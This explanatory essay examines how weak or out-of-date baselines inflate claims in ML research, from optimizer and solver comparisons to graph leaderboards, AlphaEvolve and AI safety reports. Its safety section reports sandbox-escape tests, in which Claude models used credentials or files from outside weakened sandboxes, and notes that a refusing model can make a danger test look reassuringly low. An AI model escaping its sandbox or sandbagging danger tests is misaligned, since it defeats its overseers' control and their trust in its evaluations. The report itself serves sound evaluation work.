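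Small tuning errors have large effects because loss falls very slowly as computation grows. Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation. By that estimate, a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a percentage change in computation about 20 times as large (1/0.05), so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in computation. If poor settings raised Muon's loss by 1%, they could hide a speed-up of about 20%. Wen and colleagues checked their formula with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and its settings came within 0.003 of the best loss, but that search was for AdamW, not Muon.

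*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the re-test, again found a gain of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. As a remedy, it proposes Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant instead of relying on weight decay.

| Test | Optimizer | Parameters (billions) | Speed-up over AdamW |
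|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, re-test | Best alternative | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues, re-test | Muon | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Muon, scaled by its own rules | 0.19 to 1.4 | about 1.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Muon, scaled by AdamW's rule | 1.4 | below 1.1 |
| Wen and colleagues, follow-up | Muon | 1.2 | about 1.1 |
| Wen and colleagues, follow-up | Muon with Hyperball | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.3 |

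The two groups disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both find that Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow under conventional weight decay, and neither finds a twofold speed-up. Both also find that handling the weights differently preserves more of the advantage.

Hyperball's gain may come partly from tuning. In *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed only the learning-rate schedule of ordinary Muon so that its effective step size matched Hyperball's throughout training. The adjusted Muon reproduced part of Hyperball's pattern of starting slowly and overtaking later.

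*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) separates the tuning gap from the real gain more directly. It compares Muon with constant weight decay to a variant that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. With shared settings, the variant was 1.52 times as efficient. After Xin tuned both, it was 1.03 times as efficient, and about 90% of its advantage in loss had disappeared. The share that survived tuning grew from about 10% to 21% as the models grew, the opposite of the trend in the re-test. But Xin's largest model used only 15 million parameters at a time, and Xin ran each setting once at the two larger sizes.

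These speed-ups also leave out the time each update takes. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) gave Muon and AdamW 23 trials each on four tasks with small models. Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 paired runs on equal data. When they compared average loss over equal training time, Muon led by about 20% on image models, but AdamW led by 3% to 7% on language models. Their version of Muon spent more than half its training time on updates, but Wen and colleagues note that good software can cut the overhead to under 10%.

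### Neural solvers for fluid equations

In physics, the baseline is often a numerical method that specialists have improved for decades. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as a fluid's velocity vary over space and time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid and approximate the solution, and many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it faster.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve fluid-related equations. They found 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver and judged that 60 of them (79%) used a weak baseline. They rated 14 of the comparisons as fair and were unsure about two.

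They applied two rules. The first is to compare solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver runs faster on a coarser grid but gives a less accurate answer. Researchers often timed the highly accurate solver that had produced their training data, then compared it with a less accurate neural network. By that method, a standard solver on a coarse grid could be orders of magnitude faster than the same solver on a fine grid. More than 40 of the articles broke this rule.

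The second rule is to compare with an efficient standard solver, since the best solver for a given equation can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor choice. Twenty-five articles broke this rule, including one that used software for two-dimensional problems to solve a one-dimensional problem.

McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven of them. One neural solver went from 24 times faster than its baseline to 10 times slower, and another from 12 times faster to at least 35 times slower. The most cited of the ten kept an advantage, but it fell from a factor of about 1,000 to 7.

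The 79% may be too low, because the researchers counted a comparison as fair when they were unsure whether it broke a rule. The seven losses out of ten are less representative, since the researchers mostly picked highly cited papers on simple problems. Their search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather and climate models.

The review also contains unusually good evidence that researchers leave out unfavourable comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim sampled 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than standard solvers at this task. Only 8% of the abstracts reported speed or compute use relative to a standard solver, compared with 80% of the abstracts of articles that claimed to outperform one.

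### Simple methods that papers leave out

Earlier re-tests in other fields had similar results. Dodge and colleagues cite work from 2018, including a study by Melis and colleagues, to show that heavier tuning alone could improve scores on language tasks. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes past re-tests of recommendation systems, in which simpler methods often beat six of seven reproducible neural approaches.

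In medicine, the missing baseline can be as simple as a patient's age. In *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines, Data Leakage*, Ellis and Patel used UK Biobank data to predict 607 disease outcomes. For most of them, a model that used only age, sex and education scored within 10% of one that also used blood proteins. The score was the probability that a model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it. But 10% is a generous margin, since a rise from 0.70 to 0.77 could be worth the price of a blood test.

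Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could supply the baselines that papers omit. They took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that had each presented a new deep-learning method. For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data and the unlabelled test inputs, and wrote a script that built a predictor. The script could run for up to 30 minutes on ordinary processors, without internet access or pretrained models. Separate software scored its predictions against hidden answers. The researchers repeated this five times per task and took the median of the attempts that produced a score.

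They measured each baseline's strength on a scale that runs from a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the average, to the published method:

strength = (baseline − trivial) / (published − trivial)

On 12 of the 36 tasks, the median baseline matched or beat the published method. The median strength across all tasks was 95.5%. A published method can still be a worthwhile improvement over a baseline with high strength. For example, if the trivial predictor scores 50% and the published method 90%, a baseline with a strength of 95.5% scores 88.2%, so the published method makes 15% fewer errors.

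These baselines are also only loosely "simple". The prompt asked for a reasonable baseline, and 47 of the 157 scripts that produced scores used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The instructions for most tasks also stated the published score, which gave the model a target. The researchers could not reconstruct every task exactly. The 12 results show that those papers needed a stronger comparison, but not that deep learning was useless for the problem. The baselines recovered less than half the gap on six tasks, all of which had raw sequences or molecular structures as inputs.

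### What fair tuning costs at frontier scale

Developers of the largest models can reasonably object that they cannot train a model 100 times to tune a baseline. Lourie and colleagues call extensive search impossible at that scale, and Qiu and colleagues call careful tuning of larger models impractical.

Tuning on smaller models takes much less computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, needs about a hundredth as much. Ten trials each for two methods at that size would take about a fifth of the computation of one full-size run.

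The risk is that the best settings change with model size. Xin predicted the settings for the largest model from the two smaller ones, and for both methods the prediction was 1.3 to 1.5 times the best value. This raised the baseline's prediction error by 0.0014 bits per byte and the new variant's by 0.0020, which are large increases compared with the true difference of 0.0051 between the methods. But because both methods got worse by similar amounts, the difference only fell to 0.0045.

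Xin predicted the settings separately for each method. This matters because Qiu and colleagues found that a rule that suited AdamW removed most of Muon's advantage. A developer can check such predictions with a few extra runs. For example, Qiu and colleagues doubled and halved the predicted settings on their larger models and found no improvement.

Cost is therefore a good reason to accept suboptimal settings, but not to tune only one method. Developers who can't afford even a few full-size runs can at least state how they chose each method's settings. Wen and colleagues did this in their follow-up, reporting that they chose both methods' settings by hand for an 8-billion-parameter test in which Hyperball beat AdamW. Because the settings were hand-picked, that result is weaker evidence than their tuned comparisons on smaller models.

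Many of the weak baselines in other fields did not result from limited time or computing power. Ellington and colleagues' scripts each ran for at most half an hour. In the fluid literature, the usual correction was to run the standard solver on a coarser grid, which takes less computation than the published comparison.

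## Out-of-date and under-reported prior-best figures

Researchers often compare a new result with a published prior best instead of a system they have run themselves. Luck tends to push such records slightly too high, as the SWE-bench leaderboard showed. But the prior best quoted in a paper or announcement can also be too low, when the researchers missed a better result or chose not to count it.

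A researcher who copies a results table from an older paper also copies its omissions, and later papers may repeat them. A researcher who re-runs an old method may get a worse score than its developers published, and report only the new score. The best earlier result may have been published in another field's journals, under a different name. Researchers may also define "best" so narrowly that this result doesn't qualify.

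Suppose a method scored 80 in the paper that introduced it and 84 in a later paper that tuned it better. The best score by any earlier method is 85, and a new method scores 86. Its developers can report a gain of six points over the older method if they use the original score, but only two if they use the later one. The gain over the best earlier score is one point.

### Missed records in graph machine learning

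Graph machine learning trains models on networks, such as citations between papers or bonds between atoms. Martin Ritzert's *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, presented in November 2026, collects 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method's score was significantly lower than a score already on record for that method.

The share of individual results with this problem was much lower, at 16.8%, because most papers report many results. If a paper reported six results, each with an independent 16.8% chance of being out of date, there would be a 67% chance that at least one was. Counting better scores that appeared only after the paper raises the share of out-of-date results to 24.8%.

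Many of the gaps were large. In the example above, replacing 80 with 84 closes four of the five points between the older method and the record, or 80% of the distance. Ritzert found that the recorded score closed at least half the distance in 38.5% of cases. The share ranged from 26.2% on citation datasets to 75.0% on the Long Range Graph Benchmark (LRGB). On one LRGB dataset, a simple graph convolutional network (GCN) matched the best methods, although the paper introducing the benchmark had reported a much lower score for it. An earlier study that Ritzert co-wrote found that such low scores had made transformers, a more complex type of model, look better than they were.

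A language model builds the collection by reading each paper's source files, finding the results tables and copying out the scores. It matches methods by their base names, so "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" all count as GCN. But two teams may use that name for networks with different added components, or test them under different rules. If the leaderboard merges their results, a fair score for one version can look like an outdated score for the other. Ritzert requires results to use the same metric and screens out extreme values, but concedes that some incompatible results may remain.

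The significance test also makes the problem look somewhat more common than it is. About a fifth of papers don't give standard deviations, and when neither paper in a comparison gives one, any difference counts as significant. Ritzert also doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. If 20 earlier papers had tested the same method equally well, and each comparison had a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the earlier score, the chance of at least one such error could be as high as 40%.

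Missing data has the opposite effect, because a better score that the software missed can't count against a later paper. In a check on ten papers, the software found only 63.9% of the results it should have, although 99.2% of those it extracted were correct once Ritzert had removed known incompatible rows. The 67.1% is therefore a rough figure that could be too high or too low.

Outdated scores were less common on the Open Graph Benchmark, whose organisers maintain a leaderboard where authors can look up the best score. They were also less common on LRGB, which is fairly new, so the leaderboard may not be the whole explanation. Researchers have had less time to improve on a new benchmark's first scores.

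Ritzert also compared graph methods with a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network that ignores the graph's connections. In 57.3% of the papers with results on Cornell, a small dataset of linked web pages, the best known score for the plain network beat every graph method in the paper. That score may be newer than the paper, so the researchers couldn't always have known about it. Even so, a record on Cornell may be weak evidence that a method uses graphs well. Ritzert tracked five groups of benchmarks, and Cornell belongs to a group of older datasets. Of the 2025 conference papers that used any of the five groups, 42.4% still used this older one.

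### Search research and the improvements that didn't add up

Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, documented the same problem in 2009. Their classic task is ad hoc retrieval, in which a system ranks a fixed collection of documents for new queries. A common score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top. The TREC evaluation programme supplies test collections and records how well the original entrants did on them.

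*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined results published at two major conferences from 1998 to 2008. Dozens of experiments had reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, but the paper found little evidence that ad hoc retrieval had improved over the decade. Baselines often scored below the median of the original TREC systems, and only a handful of experiments beat the best of those systems.

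A field can make no progress even when every paper reports an improvement. Suppose the record on a document retrieval benchmark is 0.30, and ten papers each add a new technique to a baseline of 0.20 and reach 0.23. All ten can correctly report a 15% improvement, but none comes near the record. Combining the ten techniques may not help much either, because several may rely on the same clues about which documents are relevant.

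This was hard to notice because researchers habitually tested on different data. In the companion paper *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues counted 83 different test collections in 108 publications, many of them subsets or combinations of the same 11. They also ran Terrier, a free search system, on one standard collection. Its score of 0.248 beat all but four of the results published on that collection since Terrier's release in 2005.

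Later writers sometimes cited this work as proof that search had not improved at all. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, showed that this went too far. The original charts mixed short queries with long ones, which give a system more information, and took the TREC record from the long ones. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared results for short queries only with each other, they found that researchers had beaten the TREC record more than once on every collection they re-examined. On two of the collections, most published results beat it.

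Their own experiments gave a stronger reason to insist on good baselines. They applied nine techniques for making search results more varied to 71 systems that had entered TREC. The most successful technique, which used the official list of sub-topics for each query, significantly improved 18 of 19 weak systems, 29 of 42 medium ones and 3 of 10 strong ones. Techniques that didn't use sub-topics often made the strong systems significantly worse. A gain over a weak baseline is therefore weak evidence that a technique would improve the best system available.

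By 2018, many researchers were using neural networks to rank documents. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin (2018) examined two recent papers, without naming them, that used a TREC collection from 2004. Lin carefully tuned an older method that adds words from the top-ranked documents to the query and searches again. The table gives average precision.

| | Best non-neural baseline in the paper | New neural method | Older method, tuned by Lin | Best TREC entry, 2004 |
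|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 0.2865 | 0.2971 | 0.2973 | 0.3331 |
| Paper 2 | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.2991 | 0.3331 |

The first paper's gain disappeared, and the second paper's method fell behind by 0.027. Neither came close to a score that was 14 years old. However, Lin notes that the second paper's main experiments used a different collection and that its method did improve on existing neural methods.

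Lin acknowledged that two papers can't represent a field. So in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) gathered 109 papers with results on the same collection. Only six reported a score above the best 2004 entry. In 65 papers, the best result was below the older method's score with default settings. The highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009. Some of the papers had other aims, such as faster search, so not every low score was a failed attempt at the record.

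Lin, who co-wrote that survey, soon took back the criticism. *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), written for the December 2019 issue of the same journal, points to rapid progress during the year. Researchers had begun to rank documents with BERT, a language model from Google. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), which Lin also co-wrote, calls BERT's improvement over earlier methods robust and widely replicated. These later results don't change the finding about the older papers. When nearly every paper reports a significant gain over a weak baseline, readers can't easily tell which new method is a real advance.

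### What "state of the art" leaves open

Even an up-to-date record can mean less than "state of the art" suggests, because benchmarks with many tasks usually rank models by their average score. Suppose the old record holder scores 70 on each of ten tasks, while a new model scores 69 on nine of them and 85 on the tenth. The new model averages 70.6, so it becomes the state of the art despite doing worse on nine of the ten tasks.

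Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, tests for three properties that readers may assume a record holder has:

- The average lead should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the leads on individual tasks.
- The leader should win on more than 60% of tasks.
- Reversing the ranking should require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

The new model in the example fails all three. Its lead of 0.6 is about 0.12 standard deviations, it wins on 10% of tasks, and removing one task puts the old model ahead.

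Oh compared every pair among the top models on ten benchmarks, using 20 models on most and 14 on two. The higher-scoring model failed at least one test in about 52% of all pairs, including 39% of pairs on the language-model exam MMLU and 75% on one time-series forecasting benchmark.

That total depends partly on how Oh counted the benchmarks. One collection of tasks on data tables appears three times, and the forecasting benchmark appears twice, scored in different ways. Both have high failure rates, so counting each of the seven underlying collections once lowers the average to about 50%. The failure rate was below half on four of the seven, including both language-model benchmarks.

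The scoring rule also affects the ranking in the forecasting results. With the same models and datasets, the failure rate was 62% when the benchmark averaged absolute errors and 75% when it averaged squared errors. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one unusual dataset can determine which model comes first.

A record can fail a test and still be true, and it may fail only narrowly. A model that wins on 34 of MMLU's 57 subjects fails the second test because its share is just under 60%. Oh accepts that average scores help people find good models, and asks only that researchers match their wording to their evidence. "Ranks first on this benchmark" would be accurate in all these cases. Publishing the share of tasks won would let readers judge how broad the lead is, without new experiments.

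### AlphaEvolve and the 4-by-4 matrix

For claims of mathematical discovery, the baseline is instead everything that anyone has already proved or constructed. The two disputes that follow are about what was already known. They are not evidence that AI systems can't solve major open problems, which AI systems have since done.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and software keeps the highest-scoring versions. The announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reported a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. According to the company, this improved on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm, "previously known as the best in this setting".

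The ordinary method of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix can be split into four 2-by-2 blocks, so applying his method first to the blocks and then inside them takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications.

But Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that needs only 48, as the MaplePrimes post *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* pointed out a week after the announcement. It uses the identity

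(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁a₂ + b₁b₂

where the a's come from a row of the first matrix and the b's from a column of the second. One multiplication on the left gives the sum of two products that the answer needs, plus two unwanted terms. One unwanted term involves only the row and the other only the column, so each can be calculated once and subtracted wherever it appears. The rows take eight multiplications, the columns take eight, and the 16 entries take two each, for a total of 48. In 1970, Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46.

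These methods were obscure but still known. The blog post *Matrix multiplication update* (2022) mentioned Winograd's "little-known" method while discussing AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system.

Google DeepMind had a good reason to leave them out. Winograd's identity requires a₂b₂ to equal b₂a₂, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods don't require this, so they also work when each entry is itself a matrix, and repeating them on smaller and smaller blocks speeds up the multiplication of large matrices. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which can be split into 4-by-4 grids six times over, AlphaEvolve's method needs (48/49)⁶ times as many multiplications as Strassen's, or about 12% fewer.

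| Method | Multiplications | Can be repeated on blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 64 | Yes |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | No |
| Strassen, 1969, applied twice | 49 | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | No |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Yes, but only in binary arithmetic |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Yes |

AlphaEvolve's algorithm uses one fewer multiplication than Strassen's, the same number as Winograd's and two more than Waksman's. Strassen's is the right comparison for methods that work on blocks, but the announcement indicated this only with the words "in this setting". The technical paper, also titled *AlphaEvolve*, is clearer. Its footnote says that algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but can't be applied recursively to larger matrices.

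The record may be in doubt even within that narrower category. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) credits AlphaEvolve with the discovery, but a footnote says that an earlier work announced a "similar result". If that result was equivalent, the prior best was already 48 multiplications. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still credits AlphaEvolve with the first such method over the complex numbers.

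Another objection concerned the method's usefulness. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, noted that it uses complex numbers even when both matrices are real. One complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the true count for real matrices could be from 50 to 144. Dumas and colleagues soon converted the method to one that uses only rational coefficients and still needs 48 multiplications.

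Counting only multiplications also leaves out additions. The MaplePrimes post lists 1,264 additions for AlphaEvolve's original version and 132 for an optimised version of Strassen's. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) describes a version with 48 multiplications and 204 additions and other simple operations, or 252 operations in total. The ordinary method needs only 112 (64 multiplications and 48 additions). Using fewer multiplications helps mainly when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying blocks takes far more computation than adding them.

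For AlphaEvolve's other mathematical results, Google DeepMind announced that the system matched the best known solutions to about 75% of more than 50 problems and improved on them in 20%, "to the best of our knowledge". Davis objected that Google DeepMind had published only the problems with improvements. Outsiders could therefore check the prior best only for those problems and couldn't verify the overall success rate.

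### The Erdős problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists them and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others.

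Bloom replied that this badly misrepresented what had happened. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. On his website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

The mistake was to treat one person's list of open problems as a record of everything mathematicians knew. GPT-5 was credited with solving ten problems that the list marked as open, but all ten already had published solutions. When a benchmark score used as a baseline is a few points out of date, part of the claimed gain may remain, but a missed proof removes all of it.

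GPT-5's work was still useful as literature search. The relevant baseline for that claim is what Bloom and the site's other contributors had found, and GPT-5 found papers they had missed. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, defended them on these grounds, arguing that searching the mathematical literature is hard. It would have been accurate to announce that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems listed as open, and the papers themselves would have been the evidence.

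## Baselines in safety reports

Developers make two kinds of comparison in their safety reports, and the kind of baseline that makes a new model look safer differs between them. To show that a new model behaves better, a developer compares its rate of bad behaviour with an earlier model's, so a badly behaved earlier model makes the improvement look large. To show that a model adds little danger, the developer compares what people can do with it to what they can already do without it. The more they can already do, the less danger the model appears to add.

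Suppose that model A misbehaves in 20% of test cases, model B in 4% and the new model C in 3%. In a separate trial, beginners complete a dangerous task 10% of the time with A, 28% with B and 30% with C. C misbehaves 85% less often than A and 25% less often than B. It triples the beginners' success rate compared with A but raises it by only 7% compared with B. To make C look as safe as possible using only correct numbers, a developer would compare it with A on misbehavior and with B on the dangerous task.

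The incentives around test conditions also reverse in danger tests. Extra attempts and careful prompts raise a model's score, which helps a developer in a capability launch, but in a danger test the developer looks better if the score is low. A clumsy prompt, or a model that refuses the questions, gives a reassuringly low score and makes *a* negative in the decomposition. One safeguard is to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, as Anthropic did when it tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated influence campaign. That version, which had reduced safety training, was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

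### The sandbox figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

Developers often run AI agents in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace meant to keep them away from other files and the open internet. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested how often the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, gives the rates for four models across more than 1,800 scenarios. The rate for Mythos 5.2 was 3.1%.

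| Baseline | Baseline's rate | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 35.9 | 92% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.2 | 6% |

The rate was more than twelve times lower than that of Mythos 5, released in June, but barely different from that of Opus 5.5, released in September. The gap to Mythos 5 is far too large to be noise. If the scenarios are independent, the 0.2-point difference from Opus 5.5 has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so it is not good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Opus 5.5.

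Anthropic published all of these rates, so readers could make either comparison. The headlines *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) don't name a baseline for the improvement. A reader could easily credit the November release with progress that Anthropic had mostly made by September.

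Mythos 5.2 replaced Mythos 5.1, not Mythos 5 or Opus 5.5. Anthropic included Mythos 5.1 in a separate evaluation called Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, describes giving models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios, built from 26 environments. Its strictest measure counts "misaligned use", in which a model uses outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows.

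Mythos 5 did this in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models ranged from 0.6% to 1.6%. The newest models' rates are 16 to 43 times lower than Mythos 5's and 8 to 21 times lower than Mythos 5.1's. The summary in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) gives only the comparison with Mythos 5. But the improvement over Mythos 5.1 is also large, so the result is hard to dismiss as a product of the baseline.

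The results also depend on what counts as an escape. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, though they rarely misused what they found. Anthropic tested all the models without the safeguards in its released products, so these rates don't estimate how often escapes happen in normal use.

Simple mitigations can also achieve much of the improvement. O'Rahilly and Kaviani's include describing the sandbox and its rules in the prompt, giving the model a tool to report weaknesses, and having software check each action before it runs. Yang Liang (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that with all three in place, Mythos 5's rate of misaligned use fell from 25.8% to 0.1%. Mythos 5 with these protections did better than the newer models without them, so customers who already use such protections would gain much less from upgrading than the headline rates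 suggest. Yang also reports that Anthropic has not fully determined why the newer models behave better, though training on sandbox boundaries may have contributed.

### Danger claims that lean on an earlier model

Developers often use a strong recent model as the baseline for claims about danger. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with novel ones. It supports this partly by saying that the model "differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1" and shared several of its weaknesses. Anthropic also argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk (the risk that a model itself acts against its developers' intentions) it had already assessed as very low.

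If a stronger model has been tested thoroughly, a similar or weaker one probably doesn't need every test again, so relying on the earlier assessment is a sensible way to save effort. But the argument depends on the quality of that assessment, and it gets weaker each time a developer compares a new model with one that was itself assessed by comparison. If each release raises the success rate on a dangerous task by 25% relative to the one before, the rate is about three times as high after five releases, although no developer had to report more than a modest increase.

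In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of system cards, agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold for novel biological weapons but asks Anthropic to state what result would cross it. A threshold fixed in advance stops the baseline from moving with each release. Anthropic has such thresholds, but if they don't correspond to particular test results, the comparison with the last model can end up deciding whether a new model has crossed them.

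The same problem affects arguments about misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in newer ones. The report also makes other arguments, and lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, a good record from earlier models would offer little reassurance about newer ones.

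Anthropic publishes some comparisons that make its models look worse, which suggests that it doesn't choose every baseline to flatter them. It rated the alignment risk of Sonnet 5 as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models, and it described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. In one of Anthropic's agent tests, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model tested.

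### Marginal risk and open models

The choice of baseline is especially important when a developer releases a model's weights, because it can't withdraw them later. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the company's open model gpt-oss to maximize its capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. The tuned model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. It was at most slightly better at biology than other developers' open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

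The comparison with o3 connects gpt-oss to a danger rating, but it doesn't show what anyone could already do with a model they controlled, because people could only use o3 through OpenAI's own service, with its safeguards. The comparison with open models does show this, since people could download and modify those too.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) for measuring marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. Without that comparison, a regulator might restrict a model that adds very little risk. But each new model's baseline includes the risk from earlier ones, so if ten developers release models in turn, each can accurately claim a small marginal risk while the total becomes large. Marginal risk is therefore useful for deciding on a single release, but it is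 a poor guide to whether the overall level of risk is acceptable.

### What the control group is allowed to use

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Organisers assign people at random to two or more groups, give one group the system, and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but the organisers still have to decide what help the control group gets.

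In the following made-up example, 40% of people who use a new model complete the task.

| Control group's help | Control group's success rate | Uplift in points | Uplift as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 35 | 8.0 |
| Internet search | 20% | 20 | 2.0 |
| An earlier model | 32% | 8 | 1.25 |

If the control group has no help, the measured benefit of the model includes everything a search engine could have supplied, so the ratio between the groups overstates what AI adds for anyone with an internet connection. Internet search is the usual control for questions about AI as a whole. An earlier model is the right control for a decision about one release, but a very dangerous model will look harmless in that comparison if the earlier one was nearly as dangerous.

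The internet is also a changing baseline. Search engines now return AI-written answers, so unless a trial blocks them, its control group gets some of the help the trial is meant to measure. Participants in the control group may also break the rules and use AI. If a quarter of the search group in the example secretly used the new model and did as well as the group given it, the search group's success rate would rise to 25% and the ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.6.

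Another weakness of ratios is that a task's maximum score limits how high they can go. If the control group averages 25%, no AI system can produce a ratio above four, and with a control average of 50%, the limit is two. Trial reports should therefore include both groups' scores as well as the ratio.

### One developer's trial and one independent trial

Anthropic reported a trial of bioweapons planning in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, which graders scored for accuracy and completeness. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had one of the Claude models with its safeguards removed. Each group had roughly eight to ten people.

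| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

With the Sonnet 4 group as the baseline, Opus 4's ratio would have been 1.5. Taking the internet and Opus scores at opposite ends of their margins of error gives ratios from 1.3 to 6.3, though both are unlikely to be that far off at once. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, which was reasonable given such an uncertain result. The trial measured written plans, so it can't show how many participants could have carried one out.

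In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory work with either internet access alone or both internet access and language models. The investigators registered their plan in advance and didn't know which group each participant was in. The main measure was how many participants completed a core set of laboratory tasks.

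Four of the 77 people in the language-model group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8 by a standard approximation, so the result is compatible with a large reduction or nearly a threefold increase. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% probability would take about 320 people per group.

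The trial's secondary results were more favourable to the models. The language-model group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks gave a ratio of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues conclude that models from mid-2025 gave a modest benefit but did not substantially raise completion of the whole set of tasks. Much stronger models have come out since, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

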